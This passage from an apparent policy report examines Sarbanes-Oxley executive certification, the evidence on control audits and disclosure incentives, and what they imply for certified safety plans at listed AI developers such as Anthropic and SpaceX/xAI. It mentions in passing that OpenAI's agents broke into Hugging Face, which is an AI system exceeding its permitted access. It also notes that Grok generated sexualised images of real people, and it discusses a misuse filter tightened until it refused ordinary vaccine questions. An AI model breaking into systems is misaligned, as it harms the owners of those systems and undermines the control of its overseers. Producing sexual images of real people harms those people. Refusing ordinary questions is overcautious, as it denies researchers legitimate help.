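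In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption, under which only "large accelerated filers" would need attestation. According to the law firm Venable (2026), a company would have that status if it had a float of at least $2 billion in two successive years and had reported to the SEC for at least 60 consecutive months. Management would still have to make its own assessment, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. The proposal had not become a final rule by August 2026.

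| | Existing rule | SEC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Float that triggers attestation | $75 million, or $700 million if revenue is under $100 million | $2 billion, two years running |
| Reporting history needed | 12 months | 60 months |
| First attestation for a large company that listed in late 2026 | Annual report for 2027, due in early 2028 | Annual report for 2031, due in early 2032 |

The last row assumes that the company's financial year is the calendar year. The SEC estimates that 26.7 percent of reporting companies would become exempt from attestation, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The companies still covered would account for 93.5 percent of the market's public float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Based on these figures, the proposal appears to relieve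 small companies.

However, the 60-month condition applies regardless of size, so it would exempt the largest new listings in history during the years when their controls are newest. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), if the rules took effect in 2027, companies would reassess their status as of 31 December 2026. An AI developer that listed in 2026 could therefore go straight from the newcomer's exemption to the new one, without having to comply in between.

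### One weakness, from discovery to publication

Suppose a listed AI developer sells access to its models through prepaid annual contracts. It has quarterly revenue of $900 million and profit of $60 million.

On 9 September, a junior manager in revenue accounting checks 30 contracts. In four of them, a salesperson has promised by email that the customer can cancel and get its money back. Because of these promises, the company has counted $3 million as revenue too early. Nobody in accounting normally sees such emails, because no procedure tells the sales staff to pass them on. The junior manager writes to her head of department.

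At the end of the quarter, the head of department must sign a sub-certification that he knows of no control failures in his area except those he lists. He would rather not list this one, since $3 million is a third of one percent of revenue and his staff can correct it in an afternoon. But the junior manager's message is on file, and his statement would be false without the entry, so he lists it. The head of sales must certify that his staff have disclosed all side promises to customers, so he asks them, apparently for the first time, and learns of eleven more.

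The disclosure committee meets in October to decide how large an error *could* have gone undetected because the procedure was missing. The $3 million is only partial evidence, because the company signs about $400 million of contracts through the same process. The committee concludes that an error of $30 million, or half a quarter's profit, might well have gone unnoticed, and classifies the problem as a material weakness. If the plausible error had been $500,000, the company would probably not have disclosed the problem publicly.

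The chief executive and chief financial officer tell the auditors and the audit committee about the weakness, and the accountants correct the figures. The quarterly report, filed in early November, contains accurate accounts, describes the weakness and states that the disclosure controls were not effective on 30 September. Both officers then sign certifications that are true. Signing does not put them at legal risk, even though the company had a bad control, because they reported it.

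The company has until 31 December to fix the control, because the annual assessment covers controls as they stand on the last day of the financial year. It requires sales staff to submit every side promise and has accounting check a sample each week. If the procedure has run long enough by then to be tested, management can call the controls effective in the annual report. Otherwise, it must report that they are ineffective. The auditor also gives its own opinion on the controls unless the company is exempt.

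The Act does not require sub-certifications. Companies use them because the officers state that important information reaches them from "others within those entities", which is risky to sign without something in writing from those others. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, advises that the officers sign at the end of a rigorous and "demonstrable" process.

A sub-certification does not make anyone look for problems. If the junior manager had not checked those 30 contracts, everyone above her could have signed in good faith. The head of department could also have listed "minor contract documentation issues", which is true enough to be safe but so vague that the committee could ignore it. An anxious manager and an optimistic one will also differ on whether there is a "reasonable possibility" of a large error.

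### AI developers as listed companies

Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, have had to make these certifications since 2002 or, if they listed later, since listing. Two more frontier developers joined them in 2026. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It listed in June and published its first quarterly results as a public company in August (Nusca, 2026). Anthropic filed its public registration statement on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

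OpenAI was still outside this regime in July 2026. Its audited 2025 accounts had become public through press reports rather than through the SEC, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Section 302 requires Musk to certify SpaceX's reports as its chief executive, and Dario Amodei to certify Anthropic's. Musk is also SpaceX's chief technical officer, so he could have signed for its models too under SB 1047. Neither company qualifies as an emerging growth company, because their revenues are far too high. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a "non-accelerated filer", a category exempt from attestation. Under the existing rules, Anthropic would lose that status at the end of 2027 unless its share price collapsed.

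Securities law already imposes on these developers some of what a certified safety plan would require. Their officers certify "financial and other information", so the certification covers what a report says about safety. If an annual report falsely states that the company tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and the falsehood would matter to investors, the officers have certified a false statement. The company also needs disclosure controls that bring a serious incident, such as the theft of model weights, to the chief executive's attention if the next report would have to mention it. An engineer who discovers such a theft should not have to depend on a sympathetic manager to pass the news on.

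Section 302 certifications cover periodic reports, mainly quarterly and annual ones. They don't cover a safety framework on a company's website or the document a developer publishes with a new model. The general ban on securities fraud can still apply to misleading statements in those documents, but no officer has personally certified them. A cautious legal department can therefore put detailed safety promises on the website and keep the certified report vague.

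### What matters to investors

The duty covers what matters to investors, which does not always include severe harm to other people. The companies' registration statements show how such harm appears in a securities filing. These statements are not periodic reports and did not need section 302 certifications, but they are a reasonable guide to what the certified reports will contain.

Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, in *Anthropic IPO*). In discussing legal claims against it, the company also says that errors, misalignment or security exploits in autonomous systems "may result in real-world consequences" (quoted by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that it mentions existential risk only briefly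 and plays down the danger "quite a lot" (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He judges AI companies harshly, but a prospectus has to describe risks to the shares, and human extinction does not fit easily into that format.

SpaceX's filing has a similar slant. xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people, about 3 million by one group of researchers' estimate, and several governments opened investigations. The Jerusalem Post reports that the filing warned this could affect SpaceX's access to markets. In a letter covered by Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, SOC Investment Group asked instead about staff departures from xAI and whether its assets had lost value. Those are sensible questions for a shareholder, but someone worried about safety would also have asked whether the people who left had been running the safeguards.

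Suppose, for illustration, that a weak safeguard creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an incident that costs outsiders $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53, and that the developer would have to pay half. The expected cost to the company is $500,000 a year. By comparison, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. US courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size. A company's lawyers could reasonably argue that this risk is not material.

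Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that costs the world $5 trillion is no worse for them as shareholders than one just large enough to bankrupt the company. They have an interest in preventing the additional damage only as members of the public, and securities law does not require the company to consider that interest.

Investors' interests and public safety overlap a good deal once something has gone wrong. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI faced a class action and then a lawsuit from the state of California. A listed company would find it hard to treat such an incident as immaterial to investors.

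Executive certification under securities law is weakest before anyone gets hurt, when a safety rule would be most useful. Suppose a developer finds that its filter lets through 12 percent of test requests for help with biological weapons, but its accounts are correct, nobody has sued and sales are fine. However dangerous the flaw is, it cannot be a material weakness, because that term means a risk of misstated accounts. The disclosure controls may also miss it, since they exist to collect information that the company has to disclose to investors.

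Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its registration statement, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. That duty governs how the directors make decisions, but it does not widen the definition of a material fact or a material weakness in federal securities law.

The White House accord goes further in one respect, because it applies internal controls to the models themselves, to monitor their capabilities and alignment. But Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

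## Whether certification improved financial controls

US companies' accounts became more reliable after 2002, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from requiring executives to sign them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which introduced that requirement, also created a new regulator for auditors, and the stock exchanges tightened their own rules at about the same time. Officers of every listed company had to sign from August 2002, so researchers can't compare these companies with similar ones whose officers didn't sign. The requirements for a yearly management report on internal controls and an auditor's attestation came later, and small companies could delay both, so the best evidence is about control reports and audits.

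### How investors reacted to the signatures

An SEC order from 2002 comes close to a test of what a signature does on its own. On 27 June, about a month before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their latest annual and quarterly accounts were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. The order did not require a report on controls or a new audit. The deadline for 688 of the companies was 14 August.

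Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied those 688 companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007). They found no significant abnormalities in share prices, trading volume or volatility around the date each company certified. Investors also did not react around 15 August, when they could see which companies had missed the deadline. More than 95 percent had certified in time, and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market had already worked out which companies were good or bad.

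Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that certification raised bank share prices by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. She studied 40 of the 44 bank-owning companies covered by the order, leaving out four that mainly did other business, such as the insurer MetLife. She used share prices from January to May 2002 to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with an index of bank shares, and treated any further movement on the certification date as the effect of certifying.

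The first two banks to certify did so on 31 July, and their share prices rose by over 2 percent that day, compared with 0.45 to 0.75 percent for banks that had not yet certified. Hirtle attributes the smaller rise to investors expecting the remaining banks to follow. She therefore added each bank's share price change on 31 July to the change on its own certification date, and found a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 to 1 percent.

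The two studies' results may differ partly because banks are hard for outsiders to value. Banks lend to businesses that publish little about themselves, and they can change their trading positions within days. Investors learn more from a sworn statement when they have little other information. Consistent with this, the gain was larger at banks that held more of these loans and trading positions and at banks whose credit ratings differed between agencies.

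The result also depends on which dates are tested. On the banks' own certification dates, Hirtle's result is close to the one for all 688 companies. If investors stopped worrying when the first companies signed, a test of each company's own date would miss most of the effect. But the larger figure depends heavily on a single day, the day after President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Hirtle found no significant gain at the next 25 largest banks, which were covered by the Act but not by the SEC's order. That makes her explanation more convincing, though 40 banks is a small sample.

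Other studies of the same certification order reached conflicting results. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive average returns for certifying companies in general. Hirtle reports that *Taking the Oath*, by Griffin and Lont, found larger price swings around certification dates but no average gain. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies of the Act, concludes that the methods differ too much to reconcile the results.

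A frontier AI developer is probably more like a bank than a typical large company in this respect, because outsiders can see so little of its safety work. But share prices reflect investors' confidence, which may rise after an executive swears to a set of accounts even if the figures stay the same. None of these studies measured whether executives asked harder questions before they signed.

Researchers have also compared the accounts of companies that signed with those of companies that did not. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that volunteered a certification were less likely to inflate their profits. In the Netherlands, companies could follow a rule like section 302 or explain why they did not, and no auditor had to attest to their controls. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study in which the Dutch companies that followed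 the rule made fewer unusual accounting adjustments in 2004 and 2005. In both cases, companies chose whether to sign, and an executive with clean accounts has less to fear from signing, so the differences may reflect which companies chose to sign rather than any effect of signing.

### Control weaknesses and bad estimates

Most research on control quality looks at accruals, the parts of a company's profit not yet received or paid in cash, such as money that customers owe it. Accruals depend on estimates, so researchers judge their quality by how closely they match the cash the company later receives or pays.

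Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting*, studied 705 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2005. These companies generally had lower-quality accruals. The whole effect came from weaknesses in company-wide controls, such as a finance department without enough skilled staff. Weaknesses confined to one account made no measurable difference, perhaps because auditors can check a single account themselves, for example by counting inventory, but cannot redo the work of an entire department.

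The relationship was stronger for weaknesses that companies disclosed under section 302 than for those disclosed under section 404, according to NYCU's *Measuring Internal Control via Sarbanes-Oxley Act Samples* (2021), a review of the paper. This difference is hard to attribute to the executives' certifications, because the companies reporting under section 404 were also larger and financially stronger. The study's main weakness is similar, in that companies with poor controls tend to have other problems too. Doyle and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but there may be others.

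*The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2006) also found worse accruals at companies with control problems. These companies had unusually large accruals in both directions, raising reported profits in some cases and lowering them in others. Executives who manipulate accounts usually want profits to look higher, so this pattern suggests that honest mistakes were more common than deliberate ones. Threatening to punish executives for lying does little about honest mistakes, so certification is likely to help only if it makes people check for them.

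Skaife and colleagues also followed companies over time. Accruals improved at companies whose auditors confirmed that they had repaired their controls, compared with companies that had not. This is better evidence than a comparison of well-run companies with badly run ones, because it measures each company against its own past. It still does not prove that the new procedures caused the improvement. Coates and Srinivasan note that repairs tend to come with changes in management and a better-qualified chief financial officer, who might have improved the accruals anyway.

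An older law offers some support. In 1992, new rules required US banks to report on their internal controls. According to research that Coates and Srinivasan review, the sums that banks set aside for bad loans then became better predictors of the loans they later wrote off.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company to disclose a weakness in its financial controls but leaves it to investors and the threat of lawsuits to press for a fix. In one study that Coates and Srinivasan cite, share prices fell by about 1 percent when companies disclosed a material weakness. In another, the return that investors demanded fell by about 1.5 percentage points after companies fixed one. This pressure worked on most companies, but slowly. Of 733 that disclosed a material weakness in the three years to the end of 2006, 59 percent had fixed it after a year, and 30 percent were still disclosing the same weakness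 after three. An AI safety rule could rely on investors even less, because a weak safeguard mainly threatens people other than the investors.

### Companies on either side of a size limit

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) provides the strongest causal evidence on section 404. In 2004, US companies with a public float of at least $75 million had to start complying with the section, while smaller ones could wait. A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, so if audit fees or accruals jump at the threshold, the law is the most likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, avoids mixing the law's effect with the effects of company size, as a comparison of all large companies with all small ones would.

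Iliev found that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative. Companies just above the line had lower accruals, meaning that they counted less of their uncertain income as profit. This made their reported profits more accurate only if they had been too optimistic before.

Compliance was expensive for small companies. Coates and Srinivasan report Iliev's estimate that audit fees rose by 86 percent, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million. If that company paid the extra amount every year and investors discounted future costs at 10 percent, the present value of the payments would be about $5.3 million, or 4 percent of the company's value. Iliev concluded that compliance reduced the market value of small companies on balance. Their share prices rose when the SEC gave them more time to comply.

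Market value counts only what shareholders gain and lose. Better accounts also help lenders, employees and investors in other companies.

Iliev's result applies to small companies in the first year of a new law and may not hold for large ones. The comparison also becomes unreliable if companies choose which side of the size threshold they fall on. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2007) found that some companies had an incentive to stay small to avoid section 404. Thresholds based on revenue or computing power could give AI developers a similar incentive to stay below them.

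Jenny McCallen and three colleagues applied the method to the years 2004 to 2015 and summarised their results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Among companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million, those that had to obtain attestation paid about 50 percent more in audit fees and had about 25 percent higher overheads. The extra cost shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned when the audit regulator became stricter. The researchers found no evidence that attestation led to fewer corrections of published accounts or to better accruals.

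That seems to contradict Iliev, but the comparison had changed. Until 2007, companies below the threshold had neither a management report on controls nor an auditor's attestation. After that, they also had to publish management's assessment, so the threshold determined only whether an auditor had to check it. Officers of companies on both sides had to sign section 302 certifications throughout, so no study that compares the two groups can measure the effect of the signature.

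| Study | What the companies under study had to do | What they are compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Swear to past accounts | Their own normal share prices | No significant reaction |
| Hirtle | Swear to past accounts | Their own normal share prices, and 25 banks outside the order | Gain of about 1 percent |
| Iliev | Sign, report on controls, obtain attestation | Companies that only had to sign | More conservative earnings, higher fees, lower market value |
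| McCallen and colleagues | Sign, report on controls, obtain attestation | Companies that had to sign and, from 2007, report on controls | Higher costs, no evidence of better accounts |

Schroeder and Shepardson (2016), in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control*, tried to separate the auditor's work from management's by examining accruals in later, unaudited quarterly reports. If a company's controls have improved, its estimates should be better even without an auditor to correct them. Control audits improved controls at first, but after the regulator relaxed the auditing standard in 2007, control quality deteriorated at companies with control audits compared with those without. In 2013, the regulator reported that 15 percent of the control audits it had inspected were ineffective.

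Schroeder and Shepardson found only limited evidence that management's own assessments affected control quality. Their measure of quality is indirect and could miss a small improvement. Still, the result weakens the case that executives' statements about controls do much to improve them without a demanding audit.

### Manipulation that a signature does not reach

An executive who wants to report a higher profit can change the accounts, which researchers call *accrual-based earnings management*, or change the business, which they call *real earnings management*. Suppose a company is $2 million short of its profit target in December. It can falsify its accounts by understating the debts that customers will never pay, or it can cancel $2 million of useful research. If it cancels the research, its officers can honestly sign the accounts, but the company is worse off.

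Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that companies shifted from accrual-based to real earnings management after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Accrual-based management rose steadily from 1987 until 2002 and then fell significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and rose significantly after it. They identified real earnings management by unusual levels of operating cash flow, production costs and optional spending such as research.

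This study compares the years before and after the Act, with no group of companies outside the law. The scandals themselves may have made executives and auditors more careful about accruals. It is also hard to tell whether a company cut research spending to raise its reported profit or for sound business reasons. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* disputes the finding, reporting that real earnings management fell in both the short and the long term, while manipulation through accruals fell at first and later returned to its old level. Displacement is therefore a plausible risk but not an established result. If the later study is right, the concern is instead that the reduction in accrual manipulation does not last.

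Something similar could happen with a safety milestone. Suppose a developer has promised that its filter will block 95 percent of a secret set of biological-weapons prompts by 1 March, and it blocks 91 percent in a February trial. Staff could falsify the March result, which would make the certification false. They could also make the filter stricter about biology in general, so that it blocks 96 percent on 1 March, then relax it in April after vaccine researchers complain that it refuses ordinary questions. Or the safeguards team could borrow six engineers from the group that watches for theft of the model weights, which has no milestone that quarter. If staff tighten the filter or move the engineers, the executive can truthfully certify that the company met the milestone.

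A developer that has promised to have a safeguard working before release could also keep the model internal and use it for months without the safeguard. A regulator would find any of these choices harder to forbid than a false statement, because each could be reasonable in other circumstances. The regulator could at least keep running the test after the deadline and ask how often the filter refuses harmless questions.

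### Costs, and what the whole record supports

Complying with Section 404 was expensive at first and then became cheaper. Coates and Srinivasan cite an estimate that Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on it in the first year. Surveys found that costs fell by 15 to 40 percent in the second year, and they dropped by roughly another 25 percent after 2007, when the regulator let auditors concentrate on the main risks. Some of the early spending was overdue, because US public companies had been legally required to have adequate accounting controls since 1977 and many did not have them.

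The most recent official figures on compliance costs are in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from attestation between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost the exemption, after a rise of $80,000 the year before. These figures are approximate because the sample is not representative and auditors do not bill separately for attestation. GAO also cites a 2023 survey in which companies with revenue above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million a year on their own compliance work, not counting the auditor.

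For a company the size of Anthropic, $1.8 million is about 0.01% of six months' revenue. A certified safety plan would probably cost much more, because accountants already had standard tests and software, while developers would have to invent some of theirs. But GAO and Coates and Srinivasan both found that compliance costs fall most heavily on small companies, so expense alone is a weak objection to a rule confined to the largest developers.

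Indirect costs are harder to measure. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2018) compared companies on either side of the same $75 million threshold and found significantly fewer patents at those that had to comply, especially those short of money. Another study that Coates and Srinivasan describe found that investment fell equally on both sides of the threshold, and that the decline had begun by 1999, before SOX became law. The patent finding is a reason to watch whether a safety rule takes researchers away from safety research, though a company with billions in revenue is less likely to have to choose between compliance and research.

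Companies that had to comply were lukewarm about section 404. In an SEC survey of 2,901 companies in 2008 and 2009, only 19 percent thought it had brought a net benefit in the latest completed year, and another 20 percent thought the costs and benefits were equal. In a 2013 survey, 80 percent of companies said that attestation had improved their controls, but only 30 percent said it had raised investors' confidence in them. According to a study in the Coates and Srinivasan review, auditors were the first to detect 6 percent of corporate frauds before the Act and 24 percent after it.

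The 2008 financial crisis showed that a clean audit report doesn't mean a company is safe, a limit that matters more for AI. The investment bank Bear Stearns received a clean report on 28 January 2008 and collapsed on 14 March. Coates and Srinivasan list several other banks that failed or needed rescuing soon after clean reports. An audit of financial controls assesses whether the accounts are reliable, and a bank can report a reckless position accurately. A developer could likewise have excellent controls over its safety reporting and still release a dangerous model.

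Coates and Srinivasan conclude that financial reporting seems to have improved after the Act, but that research on the cause is weak and nobody can yet say whether the Act did more good than harm. GAO searched for research published up to December 2024 and found that weak controls are correlated with corrected accounts and fraud, but this does not establish causation. Together, the studies give moderate support to making companies examine and repair their controls, some support to having demanding auditors check the results, and very little direct support to requiring executives to sign. The law gave researchers almost no way to test the effect of a signature, so this lack of support is not evidence that signatures failed.

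Coates and Srinivasan urge lawmakers to design future rules so that researchers can measure their effects. That is difficult with frontier AI, because a dozen or so developers are too few for the statistical comparisons that Iliev made. A regulator could instead introduce certification one subject at a time. For example, it could require executives to certify milestones on the security of model weights in the first year and add milestones on misuse filters in the second. It could then compare how often the same companies met certified and uncertified milestones.

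## Whether executives admit weaknesses when no auditor checks

A certification helps a regulator only if the executives who sign it report bad news as well as good. Executives certifying under US securities law have often left out the bad news. In the main study of companies that had a serious control failure and later corrected their accounts, about two thirds had told investors at the time that their controls worked. Those companies also had auditors attesting to their controls, so executives whom nobody checks might well disclose even fewer failures.

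### What corrected accounts reveal

Undisclosed weaknesses are hard to count because the companies that have them report having none. Researchers therefore study restatements, which are published corrections of earlier accounts. When a company restates its accounts, it often explains which control failed, so researchers can check whether the company mentioned the failure in the control report that came with the original accounts.

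Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies whose accounting errors could be traced to control weaknesses. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. Companies also reported fewer weaknesses overall in those years, but Rice and Weber suggest that this decline may not mean that controls had improved.

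A company may fail to report a weakness because nobody found it, or because somebody found it and kept quiet. Rice and Weber concluded that incentives affect both detection and disclosure. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the biggest audit firms or paid their auditor a lot for other services. They were more likely to report one if they were in financial trouble, had admitted problems before, had recently changed auditors or had new managers, who could blame their predecessors.

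Frontier developers are large, and most need a lot of outside capital. An executive who is about to sell shares has a reason to hope a weakness is minor.

The 32.4 percent figure probably makes companies look worse than they are, because the sample excludes companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it before it caused a serious error. However, the sample also excludes companies whose weaknesses are still hidden.

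Other evidence suggests that warnings tend to come late. The rating agency Moody's looked at about 3,600 of its corporate clients and found 72 that disclosed material weaknesses in 2006. According to Treasury & Risk (2007), 92 percent of the 72 had already restated their accounts or made large corrections during an audit. Auditors evidently miss a lot too. GAO cites a 2023 study in which auditors had given an unfavourable opinion on controls at 34 percent of companies that later restated. It also cites a study of 127 frauds, in which auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of them came to light.

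### Small companies without attestation

Small US companies come closer to relying on an executive's signature alone, because their managers assess the controls and no auditor has to give an opinion on them. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the savings and costs of this exemption between 2007 and 2014. They measured the savings by comparing the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies, and the costs by identifying companies that had probably misreported their controls and following their later profits and share prices.

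An estimated 9.3 percent of the exempt companies claiming effective controls actually had ineffective ones, according to the law-firm blog Free Writings (2018). Auditor attestation reduced the figure to 5.8 percent, eliminating a little over a third of the false claims.

The 9.3 percent is a share of all the companies that claimed to have good controls, most of which did have them, so it isn't directly comparable with the two thirds that Rice and Weber found. The share of companies with bad controls that hid the fact is more useful. When small companies first had to publish management's assessment, in 2007 and 2008, 30.7 percent admitted problems, according to Compliance Week. If 307 companies in 1,000 admit a weakness, and 9.3 percent of the other 693 wrongly claim to have none, then about 64 companies are hiding one, or roughly one in six of those with a weakness. The calculation is crude,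 since it combines one year's admissions with an estimate for a longer period, but it suggests that many executives do admit weaknesses.

Most of the small companies, however, cited staffing problems, year-end corrections, or too few people to separate duties properly, so that the same person might both approve a payment and record it. A small company loses little by admitting that it has few accountants. The restatement studies cover weaknesses that had led to wrong accounts, which are much more embarrassing to admit. Similarly, an AI developer might readily report that its safeguards team is short of staff, but be less willing to report that its filter for biological-weapons requests had been switched off for two weeks.

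| Effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Estimate by Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance because companies left weaknesses unrepaired | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because companies hid weaknesses | $935 million |

The $935 million is a delayed fall in share prices. People who bought shares before the fall paid too much and those who sold to them gained, so adding this figure to the $719 million would not give the cost of the exemption. The $719 million is closer to a real loss and is almost twice the saving in fees, though badly run companies may have had disappointing profits for other reasons as well.

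Ge and colleagues point out that shareholders of every exempt company gained from lower fees, while the costs fell on shareholders of the companies that misreported.

### Who finds the weaknesses

Even well-meaning companies tend to search less thoroughly than an auditor would and to underestimate how serious their weaknesses are. The Journal of Accountancy describes a review of earlier research by SEC staff, which found that auditors, alone or together with the company, discovered more weaknesses than companies did alone. Tests of the controls revealed more weaknesses than tests of the figures. For example, an auditor who picks 30 payments and asks who approved each one can find a missing approval even if all 30 amounts are correct.

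The review also found that when auditors judged a deficiency serious, the company had usually rated it lower at first. This is a particular problem for certification, because an executive can sign truthfully based on a rating her staff set too low. For example, a security manager at an AI developer might discover that 11 former employees can still reach the model weights, remove their access in ten minutes, and log a "minor account clean-up". No one above him would learn that for several months any of the 11 could have copied the weights.

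Companies were more likely to disclose material weaknesses under section 302 in the fourth quarter, when auditors were most often on site. Executives sign the same certification every quarter, so the auditors' presence probably led to more disclosure. Companies also prepare their yearly assessment around then, which may explain part of the increase.

There is good evidence that requiring a management report can reveal weaknesses nearly as well as requiring a controls audit, at lower cost. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, studied small companies as different parts of the law took effect between 2003 and 2008. Disclosures of material weaknesses rose substantially when companies had their first controls audit, and by a similar amount when companies exempt from that audit had to publish their first management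 report. Audit fees more than doubled for companies that had their first controls audits in 2004, and stayed high, while fees at exempt companies grew by about 10 percent a year.

Kinney and Shepardson also suggest working back from known accounting mistakes, which does not require even a management report. If an auditor finds that a company has counted $2 million of revenue twice, the company can be made to say which missing procedure would have caught the mistake. This costs little, but it only finds weaknesses that have already done some damage.

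The exempt companies may have had more weaknesses to disclose, so equal numbers of disclosures do not show that the two groups were equally candid. Outside auditors also still checked the exempt companies' accounts, and the exemption covered only a separate opinion on their controls. An executive who certifies a safety plan that no outsider examines would be under much less pressure than any of the executives in these studies.

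### Why silence can pay

In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found that companies that disclosed weaknesses before restating their accounts were treated less leniently than those that had not. They studied 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. According to *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release from the paper's publisher, the American Accounting Association, 134 of them had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. Of the 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak.

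After a restatement, the companies that had given a warning generally fared worse:

| What happened | How much more likely after an early warning |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6 percent |
| Class action by investors | 5 to 10 percent |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15 to 26 percent |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9 percent |

The comparison accounts for the size and duration of the error and how much share prices reacted. The pattern also held among companies with evidence of deliberate misreporting. The result for SEC action is the weakest of the four, as Rice and colleagues acknowledge.

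One explanation is that managers who warn of a weakness early can't later claim they didn't know about it. In a UConn School of Business press release (2015), Weber said that investors who sue over false accounts must show intent, and that the SEC has an easier case against managers who have already said in writing that something was wrong. He said this was "certainly no way to encourage the candor the law envisions."

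Some of these consequences may not be punishments. Replacing a chief financial officer is a sensible response to weak controls, and a board that has known about them for a year is likely to act sooner. The study shows that executives who admit weaknesses usually gain no protection if their company has to restate anyway. It does not prove that silence is better overall, because it leaves out the main reward for honesty, which is that a company that admits a problem and fixes it may never have to restate.

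The table below shows how this could affect one decision. **All its numbers are invented**, and the costs are in months of the executive's salary. In October, a chief financial officer learns that an important control has failed.

1. If she admits it, she pays a small price straight away, in the form of an unpleasant board meeting and a lower share price.
2. Her admission leads to a repair, which cuts the chance of a damaging error coming to light from 20 to 10 percent.
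3. If an error comes to light anyway, her own report proves that she knew, and she pays heavily.
4. If she says nothing, the error is more likely to come to light, but she can say that she had no idea.

| Situation | Choice | Cost now | Chance of trouble later | Cost of that trouble | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission counts against her | Admit | 2 | 10% | 30 | 5 |
| | Stay silent | 0 | 20% | 15 | 3 |
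| Early admission protects her | Admit | 2 | 10% | 5 | 2.5 |
| | Stay silent | 0 | 20% | 15 | 3 |
| Early admission protects her, and an outsider checks the controls | Admit | 2 | 10% | 5 | 2.5 |
| | Stay silent | 0 | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |

An executive's expected cost is the cost now plus the chance of trouble multiplied by the cost of that trouble. When admitting a weakness counts against her, silence costs her less, even though it doubles the risk for investors. Protecting early admission makes honesty cost less than silence, but only by half a month's salary. An outside check makes a much bigger difference here because it makes silence likely to fail.

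The table leaves out the option of repairing the control without telling anyone. On the same assumptions as the first two situations, that would cost her 1.5 months' salary, less than an admission would cost her even with protection. Future accounts would be safer, but investors would not learn that past ones might be wrong. Similarly, if an AI developer quietly repaired a broken filter, the regulator would not learn that people had used the model for months without a working filter. An outsider with access to the change records would have some chance of noticing the repair.

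A rule for AI developers should therefore penalise companies clearly less for admitting a weakness early than for staying silent about it. A company that reports a failed safeguard before anyone else finds it, and gives a date for the repair, could face a lower penalty or none for the failure itself. This safe harbour needs a time limit, so that a developer cannot stay protected indefinitely by admitting the same broken safeguard every quarter.

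Leniency also has to come with a real penalty for concealment. Rice and colleagues found no evidence that companies that failed to report their weaknesses were more likely to suffer for it, and they concede that strict enforcement is difficult because judging a control requires so much discretion. Answering a narrower question, such as whether a filter was running on 3 May, requires less.

### How far an outside check can be narrowed

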